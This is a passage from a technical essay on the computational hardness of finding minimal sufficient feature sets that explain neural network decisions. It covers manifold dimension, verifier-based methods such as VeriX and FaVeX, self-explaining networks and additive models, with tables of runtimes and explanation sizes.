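The parities are among the hardest functions to learn, but they are also among the easiest to explain. They are hard to learn because the subset is hidden, but someone who has the network can find it in n + 1 runs by flipping each bit of an input in turn and noting when the output changes. Over the corners of the cube, that subset is also the only subset-minimal sufficient set for any input. Other functions are easy to approximate but hard to explain. The SAT classifier from the approximation proof has the same value on over 90% of random strings, so a constant guess approximates it decently, but its decision on the all-ones string is intractable to explain.

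The curve does carry over. The following argument, also a deduction, shows that finding a minimum sufficient set can remain Σ₂ᵖ-hard when all completions lie on a known curve with d = 1 and reach 1/2.

Take any network on m binary features and any string whose decision needs explaining. Add two features that the network ignores, and let the data be the points of the Gray-code curve for m + 2 bits, with the two new features at the right-hand end. The rightmost bits change most often in the standard Gray code, so for each of the 2ᵐ settings of the first m features, the curve takes the new features through 00, 01, 11 and 10, or the same values in reverse, before any of the first m features changes.

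Between two runs, one of the first m features has a fractional value. We can add units to the network that detect this and return the class of the explained input, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur did in their proof about nearby completions. Let x be a point in the middle of the run that belongs to the string we want to explain. Every other run passes through the same values of the two new features, so fixing those two features doesn't rule out any setting of the first m. A set of features is therefore sufficient over the curve exactly when its members among the first m are sufficient over all binary strings, and the smallest sufficient set has the same size in both problems.

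Copying each feature 4R² times raises the reach to R without changing the size of the minimum, because fixing one copy fixes the others. The problem stays hard as long as the reach grows no faster than n^α with α below 1/2. With about ten extra features instead of two, random points on the curve have nearly uniform values on the first m features, so the approximation theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues should also apply.

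This example also shows that hard instances can remain even when the algorithm has random samples as well as a context indicator. A program can easily recognise points on this curve, and it can draw any number of random ones by picking a position in the Gray code and an angle on the arc. Neither ability helps, because the curve has exponentially many parts and any feasible sample misses nearly all of them. Ruling out the example requires assuming that the volume is small, which is a separate assumption from low dimension.

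### Flat data and complicated classifiers

A small volume and a straight manifold still do not guarantee a fast exact check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers the problem of deciding whether a network with only d input coordinates has a positive output anywhere. This is the same as a sufficiency check for data on a flat d-dimensional sheet. If the network assigns class 1 to positive outputs and x has class 0, the empty set is sufficient for x exactly when the output is never positive on the sheet.

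The networks are piecewise linear, so one can answer by going through every region where the network is linear. A network with ℓ layers and at most w units in each hidden layer can have on the order of w^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the number can reach about 2 × 10¹⁷ at d = 7 and 10⁵¹ at d = 26.

Froese and colleagues proved that this enumeration is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that every algorithm for satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables. The new results also make it very unlikely that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that d affects only a constant factor in the running time and the exponent of w stays the same for all d. This holds even for networks with a single hidden layer, and adding layers moves the problem higher in the hierarchy of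 classes believed to be intractable in this sense.

If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even at d = 1, where the data lie on a straight line. A simple network shows why depth matters. A few units can compute 1 − |2u − 1|, which folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. After 50 folds, the output rises and falls across the interval in about 10¹⁵ linear pieces, and the class can change on each of them.

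The check with a net does not avoid this problem, because the folded network has a Lipschitz constant of 2⁵⁰ and the net would need a spacing of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The check is feasible only if the manifold has low dimension and small volume, and the classifier's output changes slowly along it. The manifold hypothesis provides only the low dimension.

### The cost at measured dimensions

Suppose, as a best case, that the data manifold is no larger than a unit cube of d dimensions and that a net at ε = 0.1 is fine enough for the classifier. The table shows the calculated counts for a net and an exhaustive search at several of the dimension estimates. The estimate of 97 is the average that Kiani and colleagues obtained from a diffusion model, and the others come from nearest-neighbour distances.

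| Images | d | Points in the net | Sets of d pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, lowest estimate | 7 | 10⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Handwritten digits, rescaled estimate | 14 | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Handwritten digits, diffusion model | 97 | 10⁹⁷ | 10¹²⁶ |
| ImageNet, lowest estimate | 26 | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁰⁸ |
| ImageNet, highest published estimate | 43 | 10⁴³ | 7 × 10¹⁶⁹ |

At d = 7, a graphics processor that classifies 10,000 small images per second would process the net in 17 minutes, and the results could be reused for every later explanation of the same network. The same processor would need about 300 years at d = 14 and more than 20,000 times the age of the universe at d = 26.

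These counts would also be higher if closeness were measured by straight-line distance instead of one coordinate at a time. A ball of radius 0.1 then fills so little of a 26-dimensional cube that a net needs at least 2 × 10²⁹ points. An ordinary dataset is too small to serve as a net at ε = 0.1. With closeness again measured by coordinate, a million photographs spread evenly over 26 dimensions form a net only at ε of about 0.6, more than half the width of the data.

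Choosing the pixels is a smaller obstacle once a net exists. On the net of ten million digits, the greedy algorithm for set cover needs about eight seconds for each pixel it picks, at a billion comparisons per second. Trying all sets of seven pixels at the same speed would take roughly 80 million years. The greedy algorithm guarantees a set at most about 17 times the minimum size, which is a weak guarantee if the minimum is seven, though the result may be much better in practice. Low dimension would therefore make the approximate problem feasible for the digits at d = 7. A faster search over pixel sets would not help with photographs, because the net itself is infeasible to build.

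Without a net, the problem can also remain hard when a small sufficient set is known to exist. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) considers classifiers that take a majority vote among small decision diagrams. Finding a minimum sufficient set for such a classifier over all completions is coNP-hard even if the set has constant size. The constant size leaves only polynomially many candidates, but checking them is still hard.

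The assumption of a unit cube is also difficult to test. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, point out that curvature, reach and volume are rarely observable for realistic data, because nobody knows the process that generates the data and even the dimension is uncertain. They therefore built image collections from simple shapes and photographed objects by varying three or four known factors, such as rotation and scale, in steps small enough to compute the geometry almost exactly from the differences between neighbouring images. The method depends on knowing the factors and sampling them densely, so it doesn't extend to 26 unknown factors.

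Reconstructing the manifold from more data is not simple either. Koulakis and Seibold cite a theorem by Genovese and colleagues that the worst-case error of the best possible reconstruction from N slightly noisy samples shrinks roughly like N^(−2/(2+d)), where d is the manifold's dimension. This rate does not depend on the number of pixels. Halving the error therefore takes about 8 times as many samples at d = 4, 16,000 times at d = 26, and 6 million times at d = 43.

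### Small sets for most inputs

Hard instances can also be avoided without relying on the dimension of the data. The 2021 algorithm of Blanc, Lange and Tan finds small relevant sets for most uniformly random strings, which fill the whole cube. Let p be the share of inputs on which it may fail, e the share of completions that may change the decision, and C the classifier's average complexity. The running time is polynomial in n, C, 1/e and 1/p. The size of the sets is polynomial in C, 1/e and 1/p and does not depend on n.

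The proof uses a theorem by Clifford Smyth, which implies that if most inputs have small sufficient sets, some shallow decision tree agrees with the classifier on most inputs. The features that the tree tests on the path to an input's leaf are a candidate explanation for that input.

Averaging shows that most of these candidates are good. If a tree disagrees with the classifier on 0.5% of inputs, at most 10% of inputs can be in leaves where the disagreement exceeds 5%, since otherwise the overall rate would be above 0.5%. Excluding those inputs, and the 0.5% on which the tree disagrees with the classifier, leaves at least 89.5%. For each remaining input, every completion that agrees on the tested features ends in the same leaf, and at least 95% of those completions keep the decision.

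The algorithm chooses each feature using noise sensitivity, the chance that the output changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability. Suppose the classifier is the parity of two features and the probability of redrawing each feature is 10%. The noise sensitivity is then 9.5%. Fixing either of the two features lowers it to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged.

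A more obvious rule is to add the feature that most increases the share of completions with the right decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin use this rule in their anchors method, a popular heuristic for finding such sets. The rule fails on the parity because no single feature raises the share above one half, so the method may add all the irrelevant features before it finds the two that matter.

The bound on explanation size is polynomial but very large. For C = 10 and e = p = 0.1, the bound in the proof is about 10⁶³ features, ignoring constants, while the whole photograph has only 150,528 values. The theorem shows that the size need not grow with n, but it does not guarantee a short explanation at realistic settings. The algorithm may still do far better than its bound.

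The result depends on tolerating some failures. In their later paper on NP oracles, Blanc and colleagues consider classifiers for which every input has a strictly sufficient set of at most C features. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find strictly sufficient sets for these classifiers whose size is bounded by a function of C, however fast the function grows.

*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) counts how many times an algorithm must run a classifier to find such a set if it can't look inside the classifier. If every input has a sufficient set of at most k features, about 2ᵏ·k·log n runs are enough, and at least 2ᵏ are necessary in the worst case. For monotone classifiers, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0, the number is polynomial in k. These counts leave out all other computation. They are also low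 only if k is small for every input, which is unlikely for image classifiers that are vulnerable to adversarial patches.

Blanc, Lange and Tan note that the averaging step, which links decision trees to explanations, works for any distribution and any kind of feature. If a tree of depth 20 agreed with a classifier on 99.5% of real photographs, then for about nine photographs in ten, fixing 20 pixel values would preserve the classifier's decision in at least 95% of realistic completions. But we lack an efficient way to find such a tree, because the known method relies on uniform binary inputs. We also have no reason to expect that a tree this shallow exists.

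Low dimension does not provide that reason. A counterexample is the row of lamps, where d = 1, with a classifier that detects whether any lamp is bright. Suppose there are 1,000 lamps, the row is dark in half of the pictures, and one lamp is bright in nearly all the others, with each lamp equally likely. One has to check 889 lamps to be 90% sure that the row is dark, so half of all inputs need very large sets even when some errors are acceptable. Conversely, if 1,000 features vary independently and the classifier uses only three of them, then d = 1,000, but three features are enough for every input.

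## What explanations cost for trained networks

Programs can already find sufficient sets for some trained image classifiers in minutes or hours. Most of these programs look only for subset-minimal sets, and they usually allow every completion in a small ball around the input, realistic or not. The low dimension of the data is therefore only one of several possible reasons for their success, so their success does not confirm that hard instances do not arise in real data.

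### Freeing one feature at a time

Most of these programs combine the dropping procedure, also called the deletion algorithm, with a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that a network's decision is the same for all inputs in a given region. The algorithm frees each feature in turn, in addition to those already free, and uses the verifier to check whether any completion changes the decision. It leaves the feature free if the verifier proves that none does, and fixes it again if the verifier finds one.

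One pass over the n features is enough, so the method takes n queries. Later steps only free more features, so a completion that ruled out freeing a feature early on is still possible at the end. Every feature that remains fixed is therefore necessary, and the set is subset-minimal.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. If feature 1 can take any value in that range while the others stay fixed, the score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55, so class 2 always scores higher. Feature 2 can vary at the same time without changing the predicted class, but feature 3 can't, so the algorithm returns feature 3 alone as the explanation.

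The verifier finds such ranges by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. This is fast, but the ranges can overlap even when no completion changes the decision, because intervals don't capture how the units vary together. A complete verifier then has to split the problem into cases. In most image networks, each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. A unit whose sum has the same sign throughout the region behaves linearly there. For any other unit, the verifier can treat the two signs as separate cases, so 50 such units could produce 2⁵⁰ cases. Freeing more features enlarges the region, which makes later queries harder than early ones.

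Two methods from 2023 use this algorithm with different completions. Bassan and Katz let the free features take any possible value. VeriX, by Wu, Wu and Barrett, lets each free pixel change by at most ε. VeriX also starts by freeing the pixels to which the network is least sensitive, because the order affects both the size of the final set and the run time. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that this is circular, since a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation should reveal. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) write in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that exact explanations of this kind are difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear units or for inputs with many features.

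### Results for small images

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the work by running the verifier on a smaller network. They merge units that behave similarly in the region and widen the output ranges to cover the error this causes. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is then sufficient for the original. If a query fails, the program tests whether the completion the verifier found also changes the original network's decision. If it doesn't, the program undoes some of the merging and tries again. In a simplified version of the three-input example with only feature 3 fixed, merging all three hidden units gives overlapping output ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. Merging only two gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so fixing feature 3 is sufficient.

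They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 units each. The other two networks each have two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, followed by one or two ordinary hidden layers. The table compares the deletion algorithm on the full network with the version that merges units. The set sizes are averages at a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

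| Images | Pixels | ε | Average time, full network | Average time, merged | Set size, full network | Set size, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.01 | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 0.01 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 502 | 231 |

Even the smaller sets contain between a fifth and a third of the pixels, although ε is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring grey levels are about 0.004 apart. An ε of 0.01 therefore allows each pixel of a stored image to change by at most two grey levels. The ε of 0.001 used for CIFAR-10 is less than one grey level, so the CIFAR-10 sets protect the decision only against changes too small for an ordinary image file to record. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues chose the smaller ε because they found that the CIFAR-10 network was not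 very robust.

Some pixels may also be in the sets only because time ran out or the verifier's bounds were too loose. Set sizes varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 129 pixels for the MNIST sets from merged networks.

They also compared their sets with those from two heuristics, anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets), which test sampled completions instead of proving sufficiency. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its sets were sufficient for MNIST, 17% for GTSRB and 3% for CIFAR-10. SIS took between 1.5 and 9 minutes, and 22%, 6% and 0% of its sets were sufficient. Most sets found by sampling were therefore not strictly sufficient, even in a tiny ball. The comparison gives little evidence of how well the heuristics find δ-relevant sets.

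The deletion algorithm would be slow for large photographs. The traffic-sign network took about 23 seconds per query. At that speed, with one query per pixel, an ImageNet photograph of 50,176 pixels would take 13 days, and networks for ImageNet are far larger.

### Freeing many pixels at once

VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, tests blocks of pixels. If the verifier proves that a whole block can be free, one query replaces many. Otherwise the program divides the block and tests the parts. This takes roughly a hundred queries instead of 784 if only 10 of 784 pixels have to stay fixed, but it saves few queries if half of the pixels do.

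A program can't test each pixel separately and then free all those that pass, because two pixels may be harmless individually but change the decision together. Boumazouza and colleagues solve this by using not only the verifier's yes-or-no answer but also a linear upper bound it calculates on how much each rival class can gain from each pixel. Suppose the bound puts the only rival 5 points behind at x, and three pixels could add at most 1, 2 and 4 points. The first two pixels can be free together because they add at most 3 points, but all three can't because their total of 7 is more than 5.

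With one rival class, freeing the pixels with the smallest contributions first leaves the fewest pixels fixed, as sorting the weights does for a perceptron. With several rivals, choosing which pixels to free is a knapsack problem with one limit per rival. The solution is the smallest set of fixed pixels that the bounds can justify, but it may be much larger than the true minimum if the bounds are loose. If they are too loose to confirm the decision at x, the program can't free any pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore begin with a region in which only a limited number of pixels can change at once, which tightens the bounds, and then repeat the calculation for the remaining pixels.

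They report smaller sets and shorter run times than VeriX+ on medium and large networks. They also report the first such sets for a ResNet (a common type of deep image network) on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are intractable. To measure how far a set might be from subset-minimal, they use adversarial attacks to find pixels that must stay fixed. VeriX+ can then test the rest.

De Palma and colleagues address the queries that the verifier can't finish. Their example is a small network trained on nine measurements of breast tumours. The deletion algorithm frees the first five features, then finds a completion that rules out freeing the sixth. The verifier reaches its time limit on the seventh and ninth, so the standard method keeps both fixed. The final set is {6, 7, 9}, although features 7 and 9 might be unnecessary.

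De Palma and colleagues instead record feature 7 as unknown and let it vary in later queries. The larger region makes it easier to find completions that change the decision, and the verifier now finds one each for features 8 and 9. The final set, {6, 7, 8, 9}, is larger, but it is now clear that features 6, 8 and 9 have known counterexamples and only feature 7 is unresolved. Those three may not be sufficient alone, because nobody has proved that varying feature 7 can't change the decision.

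The same approach helps with a digit classifier that has about 230,000 ReLUs, at ε = 0.25. The standard set for one digit covers so much of the image that De Palma and colleagues consider it too coarse to be useful. The pixels with a known counterexample cover only a small part and point to a recognisable change of the digit. Their program, FaVeX, saves time by reusing case splits from earlier queries and by switching between blocks and single pixels, but being able to verify a large network does not guarantee a small set.

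### Networks that output their own explanations

The rate-distortion method of 2019 runs gradient descent again for every image it explains. Bassan, Eliav and Gur move this work into training. Their network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each feature along with the predicted class, and the features whose scores exceed a threshold form the explanation.

During training, the network processes each input twice. The first time, it predicts a class and selects a set S of features. The second time, it receives the same input with the features outside S replaced. Training rewards a correct first prediction, agreement between the two predictions, and a small S. Without the reward for a small S, the network could select every feature.

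The replacement values depend on the kind of set the user wants. They can be constants, such as black pixels. They can come from an adversarial attack that searches a ball around x for values that change the decision. They can also be random draws from a distribution conditioned on the values in S. This last option could restrict completions to realistic ones, if they can be sampled.

Explaining a new input then takes a single run of the network. Bassan, Eliav and Gur report small sets that usually preserve the prediction, and accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, on both images and text. But training encourages sufficiency without proving it, and an attack that fails to change the decision doesn't prove it either. A verifier could test the proposed set with one query instead of n, but that query would still be difficult to answer.

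This is compatible with the hardness theorems, because training changes the network so that small sets are more likely to work. Like other kinds of retraining, it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network. In the comparison with older methods, both the method and the network differ, since Bassan, Eliav and Gur explain their own networks while the older methods are applied to ordinary ones.

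*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application. On four sets of records from banking and IT companies, the networks' explanations were sufficient more often than anchors and took much less time to compute. Adding the explanations did not reduce prediction accuracy and sometimes improved it.

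### Additive networks

Another way to make explanations easier is to limit how features can interact. A neural additive model has a small network for each feature, adds up their outputs, and chooses the class by whether the total is above zero. A minimum sufficient set is easy to find once a verifier has determined how far each feature could lower the total. If the total is 4 and four features could lower it by 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, fixing the first leaves a possible loss of 3.5, so the total stays above zero and the class can't change. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, cite an earlier 2026 result that finding the set takes a number of verifier queries proportional to the number of features.

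Refaeli and colleagues study models that also contain networks for small groups of features. They state that finding a minimum set is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if each group has at most a constant number of features. Their printed proof seems to have a gap. The proof starts from logical formulas in which every term has at most a constant number of variables and one term contains all the variables. Such a formula has only a constant number of variables, so the problem the proof starts from can't be hard.

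The theorem is still true. A different argument shows it for groups of three, though this argument is a deduction rather than a published proof. It uses a formula in variables a and b that is true if at least one of its terms holds, where each term requires three conditions such as "a₁ is true". A standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is to decide whether some choice of the a variables makes the formula true for every choice of the b variables.

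The corresponding explanation problem has a pair of features for each a variable, one meaning "true" and the other "false", and one feature for each b variable. The model adds one point for each term that holds and subtracts a large penalty for each pair in which both features are 0. It returns class 1 if the total is at least one. Every part of the model involves at most three features. In the input to be explained, both features of every pair are 1, and the b features have values that make at least one term hold.

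A sufficient set must include at least one feature from every pair, because otherwise both features in a pair could become 0. If the set has no more features than there are pairs, it therefore includes exactly one from each pair and none of the b features. In the worst completions, the other feature of each pair is 0. Choosing the set then amounts to choosing values for the a variables, and the set is sufficient exactly when those values make the formula true for every choice of values for the b variables.

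Refaeli and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this hardness. One applies when the groups overlap so little that merging all the connected ones still gives only small groups. Each merged group can then be treated like a single feature, and for a fixed maximum group size, the number of verifier calls needed to find the true minimum is proportional to the size of the model.

The other way is to demand more than sufficiency. Suppose feature 2 belongs to two groups, and x has a total score of 1. If feature 2 is 0, the first group contributes −2 and the second 3. If it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so feature 2 can be free. But a strongly sufficient set must also preserve the classification when feature 2 is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4. This requirement separates the groups, which makes the problem easier, but it adds completions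 that give the same feature two values. That is the opposite of restricting completions to real data.

The next table shows Refaeli and colleagues' results for four of their nine datasets, using models with small merged groups and ε = 0.1. Set sizes are averages, given as percentages of the features. The "sensitivity" version of the deletion algorithm works like VeriX with the same verifier.

| Dataset | Features | Minimum set | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, sensitivity | Time, minimum | Time, fixed order | Time, sensitivity |
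|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home loans) | 22 | 21% | 55% | 62% | 12 minutes | 50 minutes | 54 minutes |
| German Credit | 20 | 31% | 66% | 55% | 3.6 minutes | 51 minutes | 27 minutes |
| COMPAS | 13 | 20% | 32% | 24% | 40 seconds | 22 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| California Housing | 8 | 16% | 17% | 16% | 50 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

On three of these datasets, finding a minimum set was faster than finding a subset-minimal one, because the program for minimum sets used the model's structure and the deletion algorithm did not. Many deletion runs seem to have reached a time limit, since their times averaged nearly an hour, and this probably explains part of the difference in set size.

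Interactions still make explanations slower to compute. For the Heart Disease dataset, explaining a model without interactions took about one second per explanation, while explaining one with small merged groups took three minutes, and that model was no more accurate. For a bicycle-rental dataset with 12 features, the average time rose from 4 minutes with groups of two to 15 minutes with groups of three. With groups of four, the model was slightly more accurate, but only 32% of the runs produced a usable explanation within an hour.

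### Possible reasons for the success

Settling for subset-minimal sets instead of minimum ones helps when the program can't use any structure in the model. Refaeli and colleagues also searched for minimum sets by trying all small sets in turn on models that include every pair of features. This worked for all test cases in two datasets with 8 features, but for only 14 of 61 in Heart Disease, which has 13 features, and none of 200 in German Credit, which has 20 features.

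Where the search worked, the subset-minimal sets were not much larger than the minimum. For California Housing, the sets found by the search averaged 1.26 features, while those from the deletion algorithm averaged 1.28 when it tried features in order of sensitivity and 1.34 when it used a fixed order. A second exact method gave an average of 1.17 for the same cases. Exact methods should agree, so at least one of the two didn't always find the true minimum, perhaps because the verifier left some queries undecided.

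The difference can be larger for individual cases. For one heart patient, the deletion algorithm returned eight features, while the method for strongly sufficient sets returned five. Refaeli and colleagues write that no explanation with four features exists, but their method shows this only for strongly sufficient sets, so an ordinary sufficient set of four or fewer features might exist.

The small ball is another likely reason, because fewer ReLUs can change sign inside it and the verifier has fewer cases to check. Refaeli and colleagues tested the effect of the ball's size by letting the continuous features in Heart Disease vary over their whole range in the training data instead of by at most 0.1. The strongly sufficient sets grew from 29% to 61% of the features, and the average time rose from 131 to 303 seconds. The deletion algorithm's sets also doubled, from 27% to 54%, but its average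 time hardly changed. About a fifth of the deletion runs failed to finish in each setting, which may hide part of the effect. On a larger dataset of census records, increasing ε mainly made the slowest cases slower, and most stayed easy.

For images, the ball also makes these results nearly irrelevant to realistic completions. A realistic picture that differs from a handwritten 7 by at most two grey levels per pixel is almost certainly also a 7. If the network classifies such pictures correctly, the empty set is sufficient for realistic completions in the ball, so no pixels need to be fixed. The 204 pixels in the average MNIST set therefore mostly measure how sensitive the network is to unrealistic changes.

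Random forests, a kind of tree ensemble, can sometimes be explained without limiting the explanation to a small ball. Finding even a subset-minimal set for a random forest is hard in general, but in 2021 Izza and Marques-Silva translated the problem into logical formulas that a SAT solver could handle for forests of practical size. They let the free features take any value. The solver receives only the trees and the input, not the data, so its speed must come from the trees themselves, the limited number of features or the weaker goal of a subset-minimal set.

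Trained networks may also compute simpler functions than the networks in the hardness proofs. On MNIST, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found smaller sets of pixels within the time limit when half of the network's units were merged (286 pixels) than when they used the full network (409). Half of the units were therefore enough to prove most of what the verifier could prove in that time. But the program chooses which units to merge for one small region of inputs at a time, so this doesn't show that the network is simple over a wider range.

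Refaeli and colleagues provide more direct evidence for two medical datasets. They trained an ordinary network, detected its most important interactions and built an additive model with only those. The largest merged groups had three or four features, out of 8 for Diabetes and 13 for Heart Disease. Accuracy fell from 75% to 73% on Diabetes and from 87% to 84% on Heart Disease, and the program then explained every test case, taking about a minute each on average. An additive model with small groups can replace these networks with a modest loss of accuracy. The small group size is a property of the learned function, and these datasets have few features, so the result doesn't show that low-dimensional images lead to equally simple networks.

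The dimension of the data could have affected the verifier-based results only through the trained network. The verifier receives a network, an input and a ball, but no information about the data. If two datasets with very different dimensions produced the same network, explaining the same input would take the same time.

None of these experiments varies the intrinsic dimension of the data while keeping the network, the ball and the kind of set the same. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the CIFAR-10 images also have more pixels, their network has a different architecture with a different type of unit, and the ball has a tenth of the radius. The deletion algorithm took nine times as long for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST, and nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension are about twice as high for CIFAR-10, but any of the other differences could also have raised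 or lowered the run time.
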